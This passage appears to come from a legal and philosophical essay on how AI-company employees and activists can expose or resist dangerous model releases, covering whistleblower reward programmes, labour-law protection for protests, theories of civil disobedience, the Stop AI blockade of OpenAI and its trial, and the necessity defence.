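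Dyck and colleagues also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers, usually 15–30%. Healthcare employees are much more likely to qualify for this reward because their companies bill the government heavily. Healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways, and the study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards lead more employees to expose fraud.

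In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), Jetson Leder-Luis studied several successful whistleblower lawsuits against companies that had overbilled Medicare, America's federal health insurance for older people. He compared spending on the disputed treatments with spending on others that had followed a similar trend before the lawsuits. The companies had settled for $1.9 billion, and he estimated that the lawsuits saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by discouraging further overbilling. This shows that whistleblowers' lawsuits can deter fraud, but not how many whistleblowers would have sued without the prospect of payment.

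The SEC's whistleblower programme, which is probably the closest model for an AI office, pays 10–30% of the money collected when original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. In the year to September 2026 it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The year before, it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people. Most of the money goes to a few people. In August 2026 Whistleblower Network News calculated that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded so far that year, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each.

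The number of tips the SEC receives doesn't seem to follow the amount it pays in awards from year to year. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) shows awards falling from about $255 million in 2024 to about $60 million in 2025, while tips rose to 27,000. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that two people sent over 14,000 tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025, but tips from everyone else still rose, from roughly 11,000 to 15,000. Awards often come years after the tip, so an employee deciding today whether to report may be thinking of a famous award from long ago.

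It's uncertain how well any of this would carry over to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblower programmes as a way to check whether states are obeying limits on AI development. It describes the programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The same is true inside a company, where dozens of people may know that a model failed a test but perhaps only three know that someone changed the result.

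### False reports, delay and conscience

Paying for reports may encourage bad ones. Beri and Baker answer that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed, because a company has less reason to obey the law if it expects a fine either way. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that stronger financial incentives led to more frivolous lawsuits. But staff still have to read every report, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people sifting tips. The work may be growing, since whistleblowers' lawyers quoted in Jarvis's *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (2026) say AI is causing a surge of tips. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. An AI office would also need staff who can tell when an evaluation result is serious and when it only looks impressive.

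A reward based on the size of the fine also gives an employee a reason to wait while the violation gets worse. The SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in the year when it paid 48 people. The figures don't show how many of those delays were due to hope of a larger reward and how many were due to fear. At least 20 of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but few of them had any prospect of a reward. Even a year is far too long if a company is about to release a dangerous model. An AI reward programme could pay the most for reports made within days of the discovery, with exceptions for people who had first tried to fix the problem internally.

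Another worry is that rewards discourage employees who would have reported out of duty, because they may not want to look as if they did it for money. A review of experiments by Wallmeier (2023), which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing overall, but that results conflict on whether rewards weaken moral motives. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to wrongdoing under different legal rules. They found that money could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt a strong moral reason to report. Fear of mass deaths is surely such a reason. This counts against small rewards in particular, since they may offend an employee without coming close to covering her losses.

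Whistleblowers who have received rewards under the law say much the same about their motives. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 whistleblowers in False Claims Act cases against drug companies. All 26 denied that the money had motivated them, though their typical share was about $3 million. Half reported stress-related health problems. People have good reason to deny acting for money, but even if all 26 were telling the truth, a reward could still matter to a colleague who agreed with them but had a mortgage to pay.

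### When there is no fine to share

A reward set as a percentage of the money collected pays nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no law, however useful the report is. Even a proven violation may lead to no payment. In 2025 the SEC approved an award to someone who had greatly advanced an investigation, but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money from the company.

California's AB 2021 shows what a percentage scheme might look like in the technology industry. Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced it in February 2026 for the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, which wanted to attract more senior and technically skilled informants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026). The bill would have banned retaliation and awarded whistleblowers 15–33% of the fines or settlements that the regulator collected.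 A whistleblower would have had to file through a lawyer, which could keep out weak complaints and help hide her identity, but would add a step for someone in a hurry. CalMatters' *AB 2021* (2026) adds that her share would have been calculated after other deductions from the fines, and the regulator could have ordered payment of her lawyer's fees.

AB 2021 failed. LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) records nothing after 2 March, when the Assembly referred the bill to two committees. Mahoney's *Legislative Update & Authorization of CalPrivacy's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2026) lists 29 May as the deadline for the Assembly to pass its own bills. The two-year session ended in November, so Schiavo would have to introduce a new bill.

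If California applied the same percentages to SB 53, an employee who exposed a single violation would receive at most $330,000, and only if the company paid the maximum penalty. The engineer in the example stood to lose five times that. Raising the penalties would help with hidden incidents and false statements, but not with a dangerous model that is legal.

For those dangers, a legislature could create a fund, financed by a levy on frontier developers, and have independent experts award fixed sums for warnings that proved accurate and important. The experts would need access to the company's tests, and they would sometimes disagree about whether a danger was real. Safety staff might deserve smaller awards than other employees because finding such dangers is already their job, but they can also lose that job for reporting what they find. The fund should pay as much for a warning that persuades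 a company to delay a release as for one that leads to a fine. Otherwise, an employee could earn more by waiting until the company had broken the law.

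## Refusal, civil disobedience and sabotage

An employee may report a danger, only for her company to release the model anyway. She can refuse to help, but to stop the release she usually needs other people to refuse with her, or she has to obstruct it.

### Refusing the work

An engineer who refuses to prepare a model for release because she thinks doing so is wrong is a conscientious objector. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, many philosophers treat conscientious objection as the private counterpart of civil disobedience, because the objector wants to avoid taking part in something wrong and may not be trying to change what others do. The law exempts some objectors, for example in the military and in healthcare, but American law has no general exemption for engineers, so an employer can usually dismiss one who refuses.

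The main exceptions are in state whistleblower laws. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a law. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that the activity must actually be unlawful, so refusing is riskier than reporting, which requires only reasonable cause to believe the law was broken. New York's section 740 protects employees more broadly, because its danger test covers refusals as well as reports.

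New York's rule seems right for individual refusals. The company can give the task to someone else, so one engineer's refusal rarely decides whether it releases the model. A ban on dismissal would still let the company move her to other work. The rule is harder to defend when nobody can replace her in time, because her refusal then amounts to a veto on the release.

Federal law on dangerous work is about danger to the worker. Under a Labor Department rule that the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), an employee may refuse a task if she reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative and has no time to call in an inspector. Where possible, she must first ask her employer to fix the problem. The two men in that case had refused to walk on a wire screen high above a factory floor, days after a colleague fell through it and died. A biologist could use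 the rule if her company told her to handle a pathogen without proper equipment to check a model's instructions. An engineer who fears that the model will kill everyone, including her, probably couldn't, because she would face the same danger in any other job.

### When labour law protects a protest

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". If an employer dismisses them for doing so, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order it to take them back and pay their lost wages. The right doesn't cover supervisors, including many senior researchers who direct other people's work.

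The clearest cases concern the workers' own safety or pay. NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* describes a contractor that fired five construction workers after several of them complained about hazardous conditions in a YouTube video. The workers settled for full back pay. The National Labor Relations Act also protects strikes over safety or pay, although a company may permanently replace people who strike for better pay or conditions. The Act doesn't normally protect employees who stay at work and collect their pay but refuse the tasks they dislike. It also doesn't protect people who seize the workplace. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court let a metals company dismiss strikers who had taken over two of its buildings.

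The purpose of protests about what a company sells creates a different problem. In 2024 Microsoft employees invited colleagues to a walkout, vigil, speaker series and fundraiser on its Redmond campus to protest against the industry's support for Israel. Security staff told the organisers to use nearby public land. The organisers went ahead on the campus, and Microsoft dismissed two of them. On 10 July 2026 the NLRB's lawyers advised in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) that the dismissals were lawful.

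The employees made two arguments that the protest was about their own working lives. First, the invitation linked to a campaign toolkit, which linked to a petition from months earlier, and one of its demands concerned the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. Second, they said the Israeli contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its profits and eventually their pay. The lawyers thought both connections were too remote, citing earlier decisions that section 7 doesn't cover attempts to change a business's product or general direction, or to make an employer serve the community better.

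That reasoning would exclude most protests about AI risk, since the people in danger are mostly not employees. The Act would protect OpenAI staff who walked out to demand more guards after an attack on their office, but probably not staff who walked out to demand that the company cancel a dangerous release. Staff who sincerely demanded both would have a better case, because the Board held in *Home Depot* (2024) that improving working conditions need only be one of a protest's objectives. The worker in that case had refused to remove "BLM" from an apron after staff complained about racism at the same store, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026). But the NLRB's lawyers quoted a court's warning that employees can't protect an unprotected cause by "tossing a wage claim in".

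Employees might do better to demand a right to refuse the work themselves than to demand that their employer refuse it. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter in 2026 urging the company to reject classified military contracts. That demand is about Google's business, whereas a demand that no engineer have to work on weapons against her conscience is at least partly about the engineer's job.

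Section 7 can protect employees who protest on behalf of others. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* reports that the NLRB's lawyers sided with two Amazon technology workers whose climate group had invited thousands of colleagues to discuss the concerns of warehouse staff. But the people they were helping were also workers. A warning about a pathogen would help everyone, which makes it more valuable to society but less likely to fall under section 7.

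Decker (2026) notes in *September 4, 2026* that the Microsoft advice is not binding. A Board under another administration could take a different view. For now, the law is becoming less protective of protesters. The NLRB's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the Board to overturn *Home Depot*. In September 2026 the Board dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during otherwise protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

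Some AI workers may not have section 7 rights. SpaceX, which now also develops AI, dismissed eight engineers over an open letter criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk. The NLRB brought a case in 2024 but dropped it in 2026, after another agency, the National Mediation Board, claimed jurisdiction on the ground that space transport includes air travel. Employees under that agency are covered by a different statute, which lacks equivalent protection for collective protest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026). The opinion on jurisdiction concerned a rocket company, and it is unclear how it would apply to staff who only train models.

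### The Google sit-ins

On 16 April 2024 Google employees staged sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They opposed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine workers. Google dismissed at least 28 people, and its spokesperson said they had occupied work spaces and made colleagues feel threatened, according to HR Dive.

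The dismissed workers filed a charge with the NLRB on 29 April, asking for reinstatement and back pay. The charge covered about 50 people whom Google had dismissed or put on leave. The workers called the protest peaceful, non-disruptive and "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work" (Claims Journal, 2024). The last claim had some basis, because the protesters had demanded action on what they called a health and safety crisis among workers, as well as an end to the contract (India Today NE, *Google fires 28 employees protesting against its cloud-computing contract with Israel*).

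The Google workers have a better argument about purpose than the Microsoft organisers had, because they made this demand at the protest itself. They would still have to show that the demand was a real objective. They would also have to defend their method, because an employee who occupies an office and won't leave when asked is in a weaker position than one who walks out. Even workers who say they never took part would need to show that the sit-in was protected, because dismissing someone by mistake for joining a sit-in violates section 7 only if it was.

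Two years later the NLRB had still not ruled. Its public docket, *Google, LLC* (2024), still listed the case as open in May 2026 and showed no document after the original charge, though the NLRB warns that the docket doesn't record every step. An earlier case ended without a ruling. The NLRB had prosecuted Google over claims that it dismissed staff in 2019 for protesting against its work with American border authorities. One dismissed employee settled in 2021, according to Fortune (2021). Dave and Love reported for Reuters that the remaining workers then settled on undisclosed terms, and the judge dismissed the case. The two cases therefore give employees of AI companies little guidance on whether they may hold a sit-in in a manager's office.

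### Rawls's definition and a blockade

Someone who breaks the law anyway may hope others will see it as civil disobedience. The standard definition comes from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which describes civil disobedience as a public, non-violent, conscientious and political breach of law, usually aimed at changing the law or government policy. Those who commit it appeal to the majority's sense of justice and show their general respect for law by accepting the legal consequences.

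*Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reports that three members of Stop AI, which wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI, chained themselves to the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices to try to stop employees from going to work. The charges against Wynd Kaufmyn over a blockade on 22 February 2025 included trespass, unlawful assembly and obstructing a business.

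The protesters broke the law, or tried to. They did not object to trespass law, so this was indirect civil disobedience. In direct civil disobedience, people break the law they object to, as Rosa Parks did when she refused to give up her bus seat under a segregation law in Montgomery, Alabama. Most philosophers accept the indirect kind, since many policies cannot be disobeyed directly. Opponents of frontier AI, for example, cannot disobey the law they object to, because it merely allows companies to build the models.

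The protesters also seem to have been conscientious, which requires being sincere and serious but not being right. Their aim fits Rawls's definition of civil disobedience less well, because he had governments in mind and OpenAI is a private company. A protest at a company's door still aims to change the law if it asks the state for a ban, but it doesn't fit his definition if it only asks OpenAI to cancel a product.

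The blockade was public, but Rawls also expected protesters to warn the authorities in advance. Critics such as Ronald Dworkin object that warning the police may let them prevent the protest. That objection seems decisive for a blockade, because a locked gate would stop it before anyone heard the message.

The requirement of non-violence is met if violence means physical force likely to injure people. The requirement to accept the consequences is also fairly easy to meet. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), Kaufmyn said she would accept them, though she also meant to argue that her conduct was justified. Some philosophers think that a civil disobedient should plead guilty and not defend herself. The philosopher Candice Delmas requires only that the disobedient submit to arrest and prosecution, which leaves her free to explain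 herself at trial.

### Persuasion and coercion

The hardest condition concerns whether a blockade coerces the people it keeps out. Persuasion means giving someone reasons and leaving the choice to her, while coercion means interfering with her choices to make her do something she otherwise wouldn't. A blockade that keeps an engineer from her desk doesn't give her an argument. Rawls wrote that "any interference with the civil liberties of others" tends to obscure an act's civilly disobedient quality, and some later philosophers exclude coercion from civil disobedience altogether.

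Martin Luther King Jr. disagreed that coercion and persuasion were opposites. After the violent white reaction to the Montgomery bus boycott, he concluded that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them. He thought disruption would force opponents to negotiate, and the protesters' discipline would win over people watching. On this view, a blockade that coerces staff can also persuade the public.

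One way to tell whether an act is mainly meant to persuade or to coerce is to ask whether it would succeed if nobody heard about it. An unreported sit-in has mostly failed, while cutting a power cable stops the computers whether or not anyone knows why. The Stop AI blockade had both purposes, because its members wanted attention but also wanted to keep people from work. Yet blocking an office's doors for an hour would hardly slow a training run on servers elsewhere, so the blockade could achieve much only by changing minds. A blockade that shut a data centre until the company gave up a model would be mainly coercive, even if everyone involved was polite and went to jail without resisting.

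The short blockade therefore counts as civil disobedience on an account like King's, but it is doubtful whether it does on Rawls's. Either way, a prosecutor would charge trespass, because civil disobedience is not itself a crime or a legal defence.

### Raz, Brownlee and Delmas

Joseph Raz's definition, in *The Authority of Law* (1979), is wider than Rawls's. It includes any politically motivated breach of law meant to help change a law or policy, or to protest against it and dissociate oneself from it. Raz didn't require non-violence. He pointed out that a lawful strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than minor vandalism. Similarly, if everyone who monitors a frontier model for attacks lawfully resigned at the same time, they could do far more harm than someone who broke a window at the company's office.

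Kimberley Brownlee's account in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) centres on sincere communication. She allows protesters to act covertly if they take responsibility afterwards, and she doesn't think all violence disqualifies an act, but she excludes attempts to coerce. She is therefore more lenient than Rawls towards someone who secretly paints a slogan on a server hall and signs it later, but not towards someone who chains its doors shut for a month.

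Delmas, by contrast, thinks philosophers have stretched "civil" to cover every protest they approve of (*A Duty to Resist*, 2018). She keeps the word for open, non-violent and respectful lawbreaking and uses "uncivil disobedience" for principled acts that are covert, violent, evasive or offensive. She argues that some of these acts can be justified. Emmeline Pankhurst, who defended window-smashing and arson in the campaign for women's votes, described herself as a soldier in a civil war and would probably have rejected the label "civil".

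Delmas's terms are the most useful for AI cases because they separate what someone did from whether it was right. An engineer who secretly corrupts a training run has committed sabotage. If she prevented a catastrophe, that might justify the sabotage, but it would not make it civil disobedience.

### Leaking as disobedience

A leak informs the public without physically stopping anything, so it avoids the main objection to a blockade. It is harder to square with the requirement that civil disobedience be public, since leakers usually copy documents in secret. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, secretly copied classified documents about mass surveillance and gave them to journalists. He soon revealed his identity and explained his reasons, but he ended up in Russia, out of reach of an American trial.

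The political theorist William Scheuerman argued in 2014 that Edward Snowden's leak was civil disobedience. He thinks the purpose of publicity is to make people answer for what they did and justify it to other citizens, which Snowden did once the documents were out. If Snowden had announced his plan in advance, his employer would have stopped him. Scheuerman has also argued that we can't reasonably expect people to accept punishment when they risk very long sentences. Snowden faced charges under the Espionage Act, which doesn't let a defendant argue that the public benefited from the leak.

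In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Delmas calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism" rather than civil disobedience. A protester at a sit-in asks those in power to reconsider, while a leaker exercises power herself by deciding which of the state's secrets the public will see. Officials can't reverse that decision once a newspaper has printed the secrets. Delmas still thinks a leak can be justified if the leaker limits what she reveals and the public ought to know it.

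Delmas's objection is strong for classified files but weaker for a company's internal memos. Voters give officials the authority, however indirectly, to keep some secrets, but nobody elected the managers who decided that a failed safety test was confidential. An employee who publishes a memo about the test overrides her employer and leaves the public better able to decide what to do. The objection would apply fully to her only if she published something like the model's weights.

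Many leaks from AI companies also fall outside the definitions because they aren't offences. An employee who reveals a memo that contains no trade secret may breach only her contract. A researcher who gives the same memo to California's attorney general under SB 53 is disobeying only her employer.

### Five cases

| Conduct | Does it break the law? | Does it persuade or compel? | How the definitions apply |
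|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strike outside Anthropic | Not in itself | Mainly persuades | Legal protest |
| Chained doors at OpenAI | Yes | Both | Civil disobedience on King's view, doubtful on Rawls's |
| Anonymous leak of a memo | Sometimes only a contract | Persuades | Not civil disobedience for Rawls; possibly for Scheuerman if she later comes forward |
| Serious damage to an empty data centre | Yes | Mainly compels | Sabotage; at most uncivil disobedience |
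| Threat against staff | Usually | Compels | Not civil disobedience |

In 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risks of AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei didn't respond, and Reichstadter stopped when, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Gandhi distinguished coercive hunger strikes from fasts that exert moral pressure. Reichstadter's strike was partly coercive, because it demanded that one named man act before someone starved. But Amodei and his employees could still walk past him, so the strike was much closer to speech than to physical obstruction.

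Philosophers disagree most about damage to property. Many count all of it as violence. Delmas treats it as a separate category, neither violent nor non-violent, while Scheuerman accepts minor damage that is clearly connected to the message, as when pacifists hammer the nose cone of a warhead. A protester who broke one disused server on the steps of a data centre could defend her act on Scheuerman's grounds. She couldn't if she destroyed the cooling system at night to halt a training run, because the damage would be large and would stop the run whether or not it conveyed a message. It could also hurt people even if the building were empty, since the same machines may be running a hospital's records system.

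A threat fails as civil disobedience for another reason. Its message is clear, but the message is that someone will suffer unless she obeys. Philosophers who reject psychological violence exclude threats even when the person making them never intends to carry them out. Police sometimes have to act before they know whether a person intends violence. In late 2025 San Francisco police warned that a Stop AI member was a potentially violent threat to OpenAI, and he disappeared. The warning was not a charge or a finding that he had threatened anyone.

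### The 2026 firebombing case

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early on 10 April 2026. A gate caught fire, but nobody was hurt. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, smashed glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he wanted to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

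According to the federal complaint, the suspect was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and advocated killing. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes a passage in which the writer says he must set an example to show that his message is sincere. If the allegations are true, the act was political and meant to send a message, but even a sincere act of this kind is not civil disobedience under any definition that requires civility.

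California charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with an explosive and possessing an unregistered destructive device. The local US Attorney promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism, as Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a separate offence, so a jury would decide on the specific charges.

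He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment. The judge set 19 August for a preliminary hearing, which tests whether the state has enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet decided whether he did what prosecutors allege, or what his state of mind was. Police also arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun after a shot was fired from a car near Altman's home that weekend. The reports don't connect them with opposition to AI.

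PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, said that Moreno-Gama was not a member, though he had posted on its online forum two years earlier. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack. Peaceful groups may still be affected. Lau and Frame describe unpublished reports, obtained by Wired, in which American security agencies call "anti-technology extremism" an emerging threat. Legal experts noted that the reports list photography and observation, both common at lawful protests, among potentially suspicious activities.

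## The necessity defence

A peaceful protester charged with trespass may argue necessity, the claim that breaking the law was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater harm. Wynd Kaufmyn planned to argue this at her 2026 trial in San Francisco for blocking the entrance to OpenAI.

### The six elements in California

California judges explain the defence to juries in standard words, which appear in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). The defendant has to prove that each of these is more likely than not to be true:

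1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
4. she actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person in her circumstances would have believed so too;
6. she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

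A typical necessity case is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The storm is an emergency because it could kill him within hours. According to the Judicial Council of California, the harm must be in the immediate future, but the defendant may have time to compare his options. An emergency can also be a lasting condition. In *In re Eichorn* (1998), a state appeals court held that a homeless man who had slept in a park could ask a jury to consider necessity, because lack of sleep is arguably a significant evil and he may have had no money to sleep elsewhere.

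The hiker would fail on the second element if an open lodge stood next door. If he says that a legal alternative was hopeless, he needs evidence. In *People v. Miceli*, according to Lexplug's summary, an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to put necessity to the jury because the defendant had a legal alternative and had not shown that complaining to the police would have been futile.

Under the third element, the hiker may break a window but may not light a fire that could spread to an occupied cabin. He must also actually and reasonably believe that he would otherwise freeze, so he has no defence if he mistakes drizzle for a blizzard. He could lose the defence under the sixth element if he set out in shorts after a ranger had warned him about the storm. That element could be a particular problem for AI insiders, because an engineer who sabotages a dangerous model may have helped to build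 it.

Judges also decide whether a jury considers the defence. A California judge has to instruct the jury on necessity only if the evidence would allow a reasonable jury to find the defence proved. Federal judges apply a similar test. Under the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, the evidence must establish every element when the judge reads it as favourably as possible to the defendant.

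California doesn't allow the defence for people who interfere with someone else's constitutional rights, such as protesters who block an abortion clinic. Training an AI model is not obviously a constitutional right, so this rule probably would not have stopped Kaufmyn from using the defence.

### The blockade and the trial

Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. On 22 February 2025 she joined other members of Stop AI outside OpenAI's offices on Third Street. Guido Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then locked the front door with a steel chain through its handles. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist groups criminal trial*. Levy reported that the protesters had chained themselves to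 the doors, but KQED and the prosecutors say that the door was chained and people sat in front of it.

OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the officers cut the chain and cited them, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot.

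She and her two co-defendants, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, told KQED that they did not deny preventing business at OpenAI. They wanted a trial because it would draw attention to the danger. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena, an order to testify, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A court quashed it in December. When Kaufmyn's trial began, Gazetteer SF reported that her team hoped to issue another subpoena, but no account of the trial mentions Altman giving evidence.

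Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her about how difficult it is to guarantee that future advanced systems will be safe, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. The judge in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI had refused to let Russell discuss extinction scenarios, NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports. That suit was about whether OpenAI's founders had wrongly turned a charity into a business, and the risk of extinction had little to do with that. A defendant who claims necessity, however, has to prove what harm she was trying to prevent.

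In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The statute behind that count exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity on the premises, which may explain the decision, but the judge's own reasons are not public. The trespass count apparently survived, even though it also required intent to interfere with the business.

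The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She entered jail on 14 August 2026. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but the press coverage doesn't mention an appeal against the convictions.

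Published reports also don't show how the charges against her co-defendants, Reichstadter and Kirchner, ended. In December 2025 Reichstadter was in jail for allegedly returning to OpenAI's premises in breach of a court order. He was free by the start of Kaufmyn's trial, when he spoke outside City Hall. A judge had issued a warrant for Kirchner after he missed a hearing in November. He had separated from Stop AI, and at the start of Kaufmyn's trial nobody in the group had seen him since he disappeared.

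### Whether the jury considered necessity

No public source establishes whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. When the trial began, Kaufmyn was still saying "if we get the necessity defense". ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report, says the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* says it rejected her argument that her actions were necessary. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying the same. But Krueger is a supporter rather than a court reporter, and journalists could easily describe any conviction after such testimony as a rejection of necessity. The San Francisco District Attorney did not mention the defence when announcing the verdict.

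Russell's testimony does not prove that the jury could acquit her on this ground. In 2016 a judge in Washington state let five climate protesters who had blocked an oil train call experts on global warming. After hearing the evidence, he decided that the protesters had not shown that they lacked legal alternatives, and he told the jury not to consider necessity. The jury acquitted them of obstructing the train but convicted them of trespass.

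The verdict is evidence of how jurors view necessity in AI cases only if Kaufmyn's jury received the instruction. If it did, the jurors heard a leading expert explain the danger and still did not accept her defence. Either way, their verdict doesn't bind another court.

### Whether her conduct met the six elements

Kaufmyn should have had little trouble meeting some elements of the defence. Nobody seems to doubt that she believed what she said, and as a retired teacher she had not helped to create frontier AI. The blockade probably did not create a greater danger than the extinction she feared. The prosecution could point out that a chained door may trap people in a fire, but this was one door of a closed office, and the police soon cut the chain.

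The emergency is harder to establish. Kaufmyn told KQED that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. The best argument for her is that an emergency depends on when the last chance to prevent the harm runs out, which may be well before the harm occurs. If a ship is about to sail with a bomb set to explode in three weeks, and nobody can board it at sea, the emergency exists before the ship leaves the dock. Stop AI believes that AI development could soon reach such a point of no return.

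The prosecution would answer that Kaufmyn could not identify a specific, immediate danger. No report connects the blockade to a particular model, training run or release that would have been impossible to stop a day later. The group had also been blocking OpenAI's doors since October 2024, which looks more like a campaign than a response to an emergency. The Sonoma County District Attorney's *Zoe Rosenberg sentenced to 90 days jail after jury trial conviction* argues similarly that an animal rights activist's months of planning and quick publicity were inconsistent with a real emergency when she took four birds from a poultry plant. Planning is weak evidence by itself, because anyone facing a slow danger would be wise to plan. But a defendant still has to explain why she could not wait any longer, and the claim that nobody knows when it will be too late doesn't explain this, because it applies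 equally well on any day.

Kaufmyn's most obvious legal alternative was to move to the pavement, a few feet away, and keep protesting. She could also have lobbied, campaigned for candidates or looked for someone willing to sue. *Just the Docs* (Nagle, 2026) reports that non-profits sued five companies in November 2026 to halt frontier development. They filed in the Superior Court in San Francisco, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), so their case is in the same court system that convicted her.

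Her best reply is that a legal alternative has to be adequate, and none of these was likely to work in time. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 less than five months before the blockade. The lawsuit came 21 months after the blockade, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* gives reason to doubt that courts can stop a catastrophe in advance. But *Miceli* shows that a California court will want evidence that legal alternatives were futile, and losing one political fight doesn't prove that the next would also fail. After her conviction, Kaufmyn herself supported the argument that a legal alternative existed when she said that Stop AI was turning its attention to the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

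Other protesters have faced the same problem. In April 2024, activists who wanted to stop the war in Gaza blocked traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. One of them later testified that there were "no avenues left". A San Francisco jury convicted seven of the activists of several misdemeanours in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters*. The article does not say whether the judge let the jury consider necessity.

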